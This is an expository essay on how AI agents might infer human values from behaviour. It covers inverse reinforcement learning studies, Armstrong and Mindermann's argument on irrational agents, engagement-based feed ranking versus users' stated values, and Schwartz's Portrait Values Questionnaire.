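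So the agent has to learn the grounding of each value as well as each friend's weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat these as separate tasks, and show how they interact using a driver who chooses between two routes. The route through the city centre is short but congested. It scores −1.8 for efficiency, because of the time it takes, and −2.0 for sustainability, because of the fuel it uses. The highway takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel, so it scores −2.1 for efficiency and −1.2 for sustainability. A driver who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1 takes the highway, because its weighted total is −5.4 and the city route's is −5.6. An observer who assumed that people follow only their most important value would wrongly conclude that this driver puts sustainability first.

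The example also shows that "twice as important" only has meaning relative to a scale. If we measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2. With the same weights, the totals would be −9.2 for the city route and −9.6 for the highway, so the driver would take the city route. So we can compare two people's weights only if we score their options the same way. This is one practical reason Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone in a society understands each value similarly.

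### Learning both from demonstrations

An agent could try to learn what a value means by watching an expert who acts only for the sake of that value. But if the expert always chooses *a* over *b* and *c*, the agent learns only that *a* is best, not whether *b* is better than *c*. It may need to know this when *a* is unavailable or when another value counts against *a*.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use preference-based reinforcement learning for this task. Their program receives pairs of trajectories, meaning sequences of situations and actions, and a rating of how much better one of the pair serves a given value. If the two trajectories have scores A₁ and A₂ on that value, the rating is

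y = exp(A₁) / (exp(A₁) + exp(A₂)).

Comparing the city route with the highway gives a rating of 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. The formula has the same form as the choice model, but here 0.57 is a degree, not a probability, and means the city route is slightly more efficient. The researchers suggest that people who can't give such precise ratings could score each trajectory on an ordinary scale, and the program could convert their scores.

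A neural network then learns to assign a reward to each step, so that the totals for whole trajectories reproduce the ratings. The researchers prove that if the totals reproduce the ratings perfectly, they differ from the true totals only by a constant, which leaves every ranking unchanged. This holds if the network can represent the true rewards and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories. The proof covers only the trajectories in the data. If the true rewards are a simple weighted sum of *p* measurable features, *p* + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover them everywhere. Usually nobody knows in advance whether the rewards have this form, or which trajectories to choose.

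In the second stage, the program keeps the learned meanings fixed and uses IRL to find each person's weights. It assumes that people choose according to their values, that other motives only break ties, and that nobody gives a value a negative weight.

The researchers tested the method in two simulated environments. In Firefighters, an agent tackles a fire in a tall building, with 1,200 possible situations and 7 actions. The values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. In Roadworld, drivers choose routes through a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai, and the values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned from 10,000 pairs of trajectories in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld.

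The program learned the meanings of the values well. Combined using various weights, the learned values ranked pairs of trajectories correctly more than 98% of the time in Firefighters and every time in Roadworld. Roadworld was easier because each value depended directly on one measured feature, such as fuel consumption, while the rewards in Firefighters followed rules that changed with the situation. The program also estimated the simulated firefighters' weights to within about 0.002, but it was less accurate for some of the drivers.

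| Driver's true weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Route pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 98% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.941, 0.004, 0.055 | 99% |

The driver in the second row gives sustainability no weight, but the program attributed about 15% to it. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry takes much the same routes as one who cares about emissions. The learned weights reproduced the driver's choice of routes perfectly, and an agent that only had to plan journeys on these roads could safely use those weights. But if it used them to recommend a car, it might suggest a slower, greener one to somebody who only wanted to arrive comfortably and on time.

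None of these data came from people. The researchers wrote the true reward functions and calculated the ratings from them, and simulated agents made the decisions. For the second stage, the program received the agents' complete decision rules, whereas a real application would have only a sample of someone's behaviour. The experiments show that the method can recover the priorities of agents who choose in the way it assumes, at least when the values don't overlap too much. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the results apply to real data, and their main aim for future work is to find a suitable real setting.

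*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to real data, using choices between train journeys to learn shared meanings for values and several sets of weights for different groups of travellers. People needed to state only which journey they preferred, not by how much. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have since extended the work on groups to sequences of actions in simulation.

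The researchers in the train study also calculate a score for each value, called coherence, to check the assumption of shared meanings. Coherence is the share of a person's comparisons that the common meaning gets right, averaged over everyone. A low score would suggest that people who use the same word for a value mean different things by it. However, each choice was a single comparison of journeys, so the study did not test whether the method works on real people who act over time.

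### Learning altruism from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered evidence of that kind by having 300 adults in the United States play a simplified version of *Overcooked* online. Of these, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each player controls a cook and has 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as possible. The left-hand cook has onions close to the stove, while the right-hand cook has to walk much further for them. The left-hand cook can help by putting an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, but this leaves less time to make their own soup. Participants played on the left in the first and third rounds and on the right in the second. They did not know that a computer controlled the other cook.

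Earlier research describes Latinos in the United States as more collectivist than White Americans, so the researchers expected them to share more. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but sharing varied far more within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21) than between them. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. An agent that guessed a player's generosity from their ethnicity would often be wrong.

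The comparison doesn't isolate culture either. Women made up 78% of the White participants but only 52% of the Latino participants, and the researchers found that gender also influenced sharing.

In the second round, the computer's cook shared onions with a randomly chosen half of the participants and never with the rest. Those who received help shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. A minute of kind treatment thus had a large effect on behaviour that the study takes as evidence of a cultural value. The researchers trained their agents only on the first round. Agents trained on the third would probably have learned different rewards for the same people.

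Oliveira and colleagues extracted 2,958 short sequences as training data. Each began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when the participant put it in a pot or on the shared counter. Only 476 ended on the shared counter. The researchers described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, including the cook's position and whether the other cook had an onion. They then used IRL to learn one reward function from the Latino participants' sequences and another from the White participants'. For comparison, they trained one agent on only the sequences that ended on the shared counter and another on the rest.

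The learned reward for the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino participants and 0.08 for the White participants, on a scale where the agent that never shared had 0 and the one that always shared had 1. These rewards match the order of the groups' behaviour and are easier to inspect than a program that only copies moves. But the program's 18 numbers are the rewards it learned to attach to facts about the kitchen, and the researchers interpreted the reward for the other cook having an onion as altruism. They did not measure what participants believed or intended, so participants might have shared onions because they thought the layout was unfair or because the other cook kept calling for help.

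The researchers next tested, without further training, whether the learned rewards would carry over to other tasks. They rearranged the kitchen in six ways to vary how much effort helping took compared with cooking. In every layout, the rewards learned from Latino participants favoured sharing over cooking more strongly than those learned from White participants did. A program that had only memorized the players' movements would have been much less useful in a rearranged kitchen.

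The other test replaced onions with money. At each step, an agent with a regular income decided whether to give one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers matched "the other cook has an onion" by hand to "the other agent has the resource", and reused the rewards of 0.27 and 0.08. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often, which is to be expected because the researchers had given it a larger reward for the other agent having money.

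The experiment shows that an agent can reuse a reward function in a new task once someone has matched the features of the two tasks. It doesn't show that the participants would have behaved as the agents did, because none of them played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues propose running the game with people and say that if the results differed from the agents' predictions, the AI would be culturally misaligned. There are reasons to expect some difference. Participants who shared an onion lost only points, since their pay did not depend on how many soups they delivered. The researchers also mention a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

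### What φ needs from social science and ethics

The Maasai result is a problem for anyone who writes φ from the rules of a game alone. Two versions of a game could have identical moves and payments and still mean different things to the players. An anthropologist could find out which local practice the game resembles and whether handing something over counts as generosity, repaying a debt or asking for a favour. Without this information, an agent might infer that a man had become less generous when only the description of the game had changed.

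Fairness raises a similar problem because, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note, it can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of work. In the cooking game, helping only players who have helped before is fair in the first sense, and sharing from the start because the other cook has further to walk is fair in the second. Social scientists can interview players to find out which meaning they have in mind and check whether one is common enough to use for the whole group.

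They can also help decide whose judgement should define a value. In Firefighters, the reward rules rate evacuating people from a severe fire as good for proximity but possibly poor for professionalism. A real project would need firefighters to compare such actions, and a new recruit might disagree with a station commander. If only commanders took part, the agent would learn their idea of professionalism and then judge everyone else by it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn about such biased samples, and about features that happen to correlate with a value in the data but are unrelated to it.

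Psychology and neuroscience could supply a starting point for IRL. *Mammalian Value Systems* argues that an agent needs at least rough initial assumptions about the values it is trying to learn, and proposes taking these from affective neuroscience, the study of the brain systems behind emotion, because humans share drives such as attachment and playfulness with other mammals. An agent with better initial assumptions might need fewer examples, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while it learns. But a drive towards attachment, like many entries on a general list of values, is too broad to determine how the agent should score an onion on a counter.

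Social scientists can describe what people mean by a value, but observation can't settle whether φ should score only an action's consequences. The model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues scores only consequences, and it represents norms only through effects such as the chance of a penalty. Suppose one driver stops at a red light on an empty road because running it would be wrong, and another stops because there might be a camera. The model can explain both by the risk of a fine. If the city removed its cameras, an agent driving on behalf of the first driver might start running red lights. A philosopher could point out that the first driver is following a duty, which the developers would need to represent separately from the fine.

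Ethics also has to help decide which conduct an agent should learn from. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained on a community's behaviour could acquire its prejudices, just as children pick up racial biases by watching adults. They suggest filtering both what the agent learns from and what it does. The record of behaviour doesn't show which patterns are prejudices and which are values, so whoever builds the filter would have to decide.

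## Why actions alone do not determine values

An agent can't tell from actions alone which ones express values and which come from habit, error or temptation, whether it watches one person or a whole community. It has to supply a choice model, which is a set of assumptions about how people's values and other influences lead to their actions. With two different choice models, it can infer opposite values from the same actions.

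The household that was replacing its appliances shows how. Its efficient option, A, scored (1, 0) on sustainability and savings, and its cheap option, B, scored (0, 1). With only two options, the noisy-choice formula becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · D)),

where D is A's weighted total minus B's. Researchers normally keep β at zero or above. The formula also works with a negative β, which describes somebody who usually picks the option they value less.

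| Weights (sustainability, savings) | β | D | β · D | P(A) | Option that serves the household better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | A |
| (4, 2) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | A |
| (1, 2) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.73 | B |

After observing a thousand more purchases, the agent could be more certain that the household picks A 73% of the time, but it still couldn't determine which row is correct. Confusing the first two rows does little harm if the agent advises only this household, because both sets of weights rank every option in the same order. But if the third row is correct, an agent that assumes the first will keep buying the wrong appliances.

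A different kind of choice would distinguish the third household from the first. Suppose a shop starts selling model C, which is both efficient and cheap and scores (1, 1). The first household would choose C over A with a probability of 0.73, and the third with a probability of only 0.12. But no choice could distinguish the first household from one with weights of (−2, −1) and a β of −1, which dislikes saving energy and money and usually does the opposite of what it wants. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues exclude such a household by assuming that nobody gives a value a negative weight, which is sensible but could not have been learned from the choices.

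### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They begin with the best case, in which the observing agent already knows a person's policy, the computer science term for a complete description of what the person would do in every possible situation. Further observation can't help this agent, because it can already predict everything the person does.

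They next assume that a person's policy comes from a reward function and what they call a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes, and is a choice model in its most general form. The agent sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. So behaviour can't rule out any reward function without an assumption about the planner. An agent that acts on this evidence also takes a large risk. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the agent does, there is a reward function under which the person loses at least half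 as much as they could lose in the worst case.

Ng and Russell showed that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. An observer can remove much of this ambiguity by watching a person who acts optimally in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann later identified an ambiguity that remains however many environments the observer sees, because it concerns how rational the person is.

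Several theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They construct three explanations that are about as simple as any can be, and here they are applied to the smoker who wants to quit.

| What the smoker wants | How the smoker chooses |
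|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed list of actions, which happens to include smoking |
| Exactly what they do at each moment, including every cigarette | Always picks the most rewarding action |
| Anything except what they do at each moment | Always picks the least rewarding action |

The explanations in the table are about as short as any explanation of the smoker's behaviour can be. Each consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code. A planner and reward function that fit the behaviour cannot be much shorter than the policy, because they can generate all of it in one easy step.

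A credible account of the smoker would probably be longer, because it has to describe real human biases in detail. One such bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong the effect is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

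Even if a researcher finds the credible account, they can reverse the sign of its reward function and have its planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives. The result is exactly the same behaviour, with only a few more characters of code. The researcher therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person values from its exact opposite.

A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they give no precise test for what is reasonable. They also conjecture that credible accounts are longer. Their evidence includes a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The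 argument about the reversed explanation doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the credible account were very short, its opposite would be nearly as short.

Other measures of simplicity don't make the rule work. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the three explanations still rank among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a combination that uses the first explanation in half of all situations and the second in the rest would still meet the requirement.

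Nobody would believe any of the explanations in the table, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not expect anyone to. People routinely judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and they often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these normative assumptions, and connect the need for them to David Hume's point that no description of what is can establish what ought to be.

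### Modelling the mistakes people make

Developers choose one planner, or a small family of planners, for an agent to consider, and the practical danger is that they choose badly. One response is to study the mistakes people make when they act and include them in the choice model.

In Evans and colleagues' model of temptation, a reward that is *d* days away may count for only 1/(1 + *d*) of its size. A person choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow then compares 100 with 55 and takes the money today. If both payments are 30 days further off, the same person compares 100/31, or about 3.2, with 110/32, or about 3.4, and plans to wait for the larger sum, but changes their mind when the day comes.

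Evans and colleagues drew maps of a neighbourhood with two branches of a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café. On one map, a character walking to the café passes a doughnut shop and goes into it instead, having failed to foresee the temptation. On another, a character plans around the temptation by taking a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. In the main test, a character ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the character preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model, which did account for it, gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café.

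They then showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% judged that the character preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Even an even split would count against the idea that people assume someone values most what they choose most often. But the researchers used human judgement as the standard of success, so they tested whether the model's normative assumptions match people's, not whether those assumptions are true. Evans also planned to compare the algorithms' conclusions with people's own judgements about their preferences, according to *Inferring Human Values*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of his grant project.

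*More Than Irrational* (2025) models people who choose badly because their memory is imperfect, but assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works. When language models learn from people's comparisons of their answers, developers usually use a single rationality parameter, β, for all the comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β for comparisons that are likely to be biased, so that they count for less, but someone still has to identify them.

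Values are also hard to infer from the actions of people who are still learning what they like. A family with a new heat pump may try several settings before finding a comfortable one, so its early choices are weak evidence of its values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people whose choices become, on average, nearly as good as the best fixed way of acting. In general, an observer can infer only which action such a person prefers in each situation. The noisy-choice model allows stronger conclusions, but according to the paper it requires people to know exactly how good each option is, which a family still trying out settings does not.

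Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that outside very narrow domains no choice model will be completely accurate, because a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. It therefore matters whether a slight error in the model causes only a slight error in the inferred values or can cause a large one. They derive conditions for exactly how far a person's behaviour may depart from each standard model before the inference fails.

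An agent can misjudge a household's values because it is wrong about which products were available. When the household bought its cheap dryer, the agent lowered its confidence that the household put sustainability first from 0.88 to 0.73. If the shop had sold out of efficient dryers, the purchase was no evidence about that priority, and the agent should have stayed at 0.88. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues which found that mistakes about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference. They also cite an experimental study by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong choice models caused large errors in the inferred rewards and more accurate models reduced them. The models are therefore worth improving, even though none will be perfect.

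Developers could instead learn the choice model from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends collecting behaviour on tasks where the researchers already know the rewards. They could, for example, ask people to furnish an imaginary kitchen with the lowest possible emissions, record their mistakes, and use that record to interpret their real purchases. The method assumes that people make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals as when pursuing goals that researchers give them. This is plausible for arithmetic errors but doubtful for temptation, because imaginary purchases don't tempt people the way real ones do.

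### When part of the answer is enough

An agent may not need a person's exact weights. The family choosing between a heat pump and a gas boiler should get the heat pump if its weight on sustainability is above about 0.42. An agent that knew only that the weight was between 0.5 and 0.9 could therefore give the right advice. Similarly, Skalse and Abate say that an agent needs to know somebody's true intentions if it has to understand their motives, but not if it only has to copy their behaviour.

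*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a way to act when more than one reward function fits the evidence. The agent keeps all of them and gives the estimate with the smallest worst-case error. In the paper's example, the agent estimates how strongly Alice prefers one plan to another, and a negative number would mean that she prefers the second. The true figure is 0.39. The agent estimates 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, whereas an agent that picked any one of the reward functions that fit could be wrong by about 1.64.

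The guarantee is useful, but it still allows Alice's true preference to be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the agent can't tell which plan she prefers. An agent in this position should gather more evidence before it acts.

Researchers can sometimes narrow the answer to a single reward function by adding a condition. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one such condition is that, in every situation, some known way of acting has an expected reward of exactly zero. For example, if researchers could assume that doing nothing is always worth zero to the household, they could measure every other action against it. This assumption may be reasonable for buying a fridge, but it is less reasonable for heating, because doing nothing in January leaves the house cold.

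A partial answer, such as the range from 0.5 to 0.9, also depends on the choice model. The range is reliable only if the agent is right about how the family makes decisions. If a salesman pressured the family into buying its panels, the correct weight may lie outside the range.

### Adding assumptions or other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few normative assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer human values. Almost everyone would agree that people don't systematically do the opposite of what they want, and this assumption alone rules out the reversed explanation. The smoker's case needs a more contentious assumption about whether smoking every day is a mistake or a choice. A developer could treat regret as evidence of a mistake, or repeated behaviour as evidence of a sincere wish to smoke. Developers also face the ethical question of whether a want that rests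 on a mistake should count at all.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision can help distinguish motives that lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand and can lose only if Bob has the two cards that give him four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. She calls whether she wants to win the hand or lose it.

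If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she based her estimate on the cards, which would mean she was after the money, or on Bob's manner, which would mean she was after Bob. We would still need to know that the part labelled "estimate from cards" did estimate from the cards, and the parts of a human brain have no labels. In practice, an observer would watch what Alice did in other hands, for example when she already knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we already rely on many normative assumptions whenever we interpret people this way.

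An observer could also ask Alice, or read what she wrote to a friend about the game. Her stated reasons can distinguish between motives that produce the same bet. But speaking and writing are also actions, and the observer can learn her values from them only by assuming something about when people are sincere and how well they know themselves. That assumption is often more plausible than any assumption about what a bet means.

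### Would better prediction settle the matter?

Researchers can now use a real system to examine the objection that this argument is too philosophical. According to the objection, a model that predicted people's choices extremely well in every setting would surely have captured what they care about.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B trained on more than 10 million human choices. The choices came from 60,092 participants in 160 psychological experiments, all written out as text. They trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

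Centaur predicted choices better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments the researchers compared. Its average score means it typically assigned a probability of about 0.64 to the choice a participant actually made, compared with 0.57 for the specialized models and 0.56 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story in one of its training experiments from spaceships searching for treasure to magic carpets. It also improved on Llama in logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of its training.

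Critics of Centaur mostly accept that it predicts human behaviour well, but dispute what follows from that. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating the model's match with human behaviour as a sign that it shares the mechanisms that produce that behaviour.

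Inferring values would still be difficult even if the critics are wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument assumes an agent that can already predict everything a person will do. A perfect Centaur would describe the smoker's policy very well. It would predict that the smoker will have a cigarette tomorrow, and probably also the regret and the promise to quit, but an agent would still have to decide which of these shows what the smoker values.

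*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the argument, compares the situation to two physical theories that make identical predictions. No observation can make one more likely relative to the other, but engineers can use either. The choice between two accounts of a person's preferences matters more, because the agent will act on one of them. For example, two accounts of the smoker's preferences can both fit every cigarette smoked so far but imply different answers about whether the agent should buy the next packet.

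Better prediction still helps with part of the problem by ruling out any combination of values and choice model that predicts the wrong actions, such as a model of the doughnut eater that leaves out temptation. In some of the experiments used to train Centaur, researchers gave participants a goal, such as winning as much as possible from two slot machines. Similar data could help developers learn a choice model from known rewards. Both uses still require an assumption about which choices are mistakes.

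### What people click and what they endorse

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or articles to show people, already use the actions of millions of users to infer what they want. Social media platforms mostly predict engagement, meaning actions such as clicking, replying, sharing or lingering on a post. A platform that ranks posts by these predictions treats engagement as a sign that the user wants more of the same.

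Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this assumption on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

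Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets by engagement, which suggests they preferred that ranking. But when asked, participants rated its tweets only slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary. They rated its political tweets lower than the recent political tweets, by 0.18. Its political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left people feeling worse about the other side.

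The researchers compared the ranking with recent tweets from the same accounts, which let them separate the ranking's effect from people's decisions about whom to follow. But they studied only a snapshot, and their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Participants also answered questions about twenty tweets in a row, which is unlike scrolling through a feed.

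Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values expressed in users' feeds with the values those users said they held. They collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024 and used a language model to detect which of 19 Schwartz values each post expressed. They then calculated how closely the values in the posts matched each user's own ranking, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Posts from the accounts people followed scored 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted scored −0.15, so it tended to promote posts expressing values that users ranked lower. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, whose score was slightly positive in a second study.

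The posts that people liked or shared matched their stated values fairly well (scores between 0.22 and 0.41), but the posts they replied to hardly matched them at all (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like.

A person may reply to a post because they enjoyed it or because it made them furious. A system that counts every reply as approval has a wrong choice model, and it infers the opposite of what the person values when the reply is angry. It then shows them more posts they object to, they reply again, and the system treats those replies as confirmation. Epstein and colleagues think this loop is likely but have not tested it directly, and their data included only 961 likes, shares and replies from 149 people.

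More engagement data may not reveal that a platform has misread what its users value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people who give in to content they would rather avoid. Changes to the content that raise engagement can make these users happier or less happy, depending on the change. In some cases, engagement rises steadily until users suddenly quit.

Clicks still carry some information about what people want. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had declared with the articles they opened. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was one they had declared. But the overlap between all the categories they declared and those they clicked most averaged only 0.23, where 1 means identical lists. This gap could arise without temptation, because a reader can open only what the site displays, and someone who declared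 an interest in sport may still read about a flood in their town.

Ranking posts by what people say they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues reordered each participant's tweets this way, they found less anger and less hostility between political groups. However, most of the improvement came from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. A larger pool might have contained civil posts from opponents that people would have welcomed.

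Platforms also have far fewer survey answers than clicks. They could ask a sample of users about particular posts and use the answers to work out what each kind of engagement means, rather than assuming that a reply signals approval. Milli and colleagues report that many platforms already predict survey answers and use those predictions in their rankings, although engagement still has the most weight.

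## Measuring value priorities with questionnaires

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure how a person ranks values across all parts of life, which is more general than what a platform learns by surveying users about particular posts. An agent with such a ranking could, in principle, advise the person on a boiler, a job offer or a school without having seen them face any of those choices.

### How the Portrait Values Questionnaire works

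The most common way to measure the values in Shalom Schwartz's theory is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each item describes a person, for example "It is important to her to have a good time", which measures hedonism. Respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, contrasts the PVQ with his older survey, in which people rate abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth". The older survey relies on people having already put their values into words, while the PVQ relies only on their being able to recognize themselves in a description of somebody else. This suits Schwartz's view that people seldom think about their values.

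Schwartz derives the values from three requirements for human survival: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups going. The rows of this table follow the order of the values around his circle, which places compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart.

| Region of the circle | Original values | Narrower values in the revised theory |
|---|---|---|
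| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance; equality and justice; protecting nature |
| | Benevolence | Being dependable; caring for people close to you |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting people; obeying rules |
| | Tradition | Tradition |
| | Security | Safety of society; personal safety |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over resources; dominance over people |
| | Achievement | Achievement |
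| Openness to change | Stimulation | Stimulation |
| | Self-direction | Freedom of action; freedom of thought |

Self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement, and conservation is opposite openness to change. Hedonism, the tenth original value, lies between self-enhancement and openness to change. The revised theory also includes humility and face (protecting one's public image), bringing the total to nineteen.

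Schwartz considers the circle continuous, so researchers can divide it into as many values as they find useful. The finer division would help an agent advising the solar household, because it separates caring for nature from tolerance and equality. But neither division has a value for saving money. The closest is control over resources, but Schwartz defines that as a form of power, which doesn't describe a family worried about its gas bill.

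### Why researchers centre the scores

To score the questionnaire, researchers average a person's answers to the items for each value. They then usually centre the result, which means subtracting the person's own overall mean:

centred score = score for the value − mean of the person's scores for all ten values.

Suppose Maria and Jonas, the parents in the solar household, complete the 21-item version, which has three items for universalism and two for every other value. They rate each item from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

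| | Maria | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism answers | 5, 6, 4 | 4, 5, 3 |
| Universalism score | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Security answers | 6, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Security score | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Mean of all ten scores | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Centred universalism | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Centred security | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Before centring, Maria seems to care more about universalism than Jonas does. But Maria rates almost everything highly, and her universalism score is slightly below her own average, while Jonas's is well above his. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, a study that used the German version, centred its scores to remove such differences in how people use the scale and show the relative importance of each value. According to Schwartz, researchers usually need relative importance because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values.

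Centring also discards information. If Jonas had answered every question one point higher, his centred scores would be the same, so they can't distinguish someone who cares intensely about everything from someone who is lukewarm about everything. An agent also can't use centred scores directly as the weights in the solar calculation, because those weights were positive and added up to 1, while centred scores add up to zero and some are negative. The developer has to choose a rule for converting the scores into weights.

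### Does the questionnaire measure values?

A questionnaire has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists can't observe someone's values directly, so they check whether the PVQ answers relate to one another as the theory predicts.

One test maps the items statistically, placing items close together if people answer them similarly. The items for each value should then form a separate region. According to Schwartz, the revised 57-item version separated all ten original values in 80% of 90 samples, and all nineteen narrower values in 65%. The 21-item version separated the ten in 79% of 71 samples, but those samples were larger and came from relatively developed countries, which usually makes separation easier.

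Schwartz's theory also predicts how values relate to other variables, such as religiosity. Religious people tend to score highest on tradition, so the link with religiosity should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle of values and be weakest, or most negative, at hedonism. Schwartz reports that such patterns are typical.

Psychologists also need to rule out that the PVQ simply measures personality. *Personality traits and personal values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found consistent relationships between Schwartz's values and the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality. These relationships were generally not large, which suggests that values and traits are distinct.

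The scores are less dependable for individuals. A statistic called alpha measures how consistently people answer the items for one value, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. Schwartz gives an average alpha of 0.57 for the 21-item version and 0.77 for the ten values in the revised one. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports alphas for the nineteen values ranging from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for protecting nature. Low alphas are unsurprising when two items have to cover a value as broad as security. Most of the random error cancels out in the average of a thousand people but not in Jonas's profile, so an agent could easily get the order of two of his values wrong if their scores are close.

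Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, is harder to remove by adding items. Centring corrects for a habit of agreeing with everything, but if Jonas exaggerates his concern for other people and plays down his wish for power, his centred profile will still be wrong.

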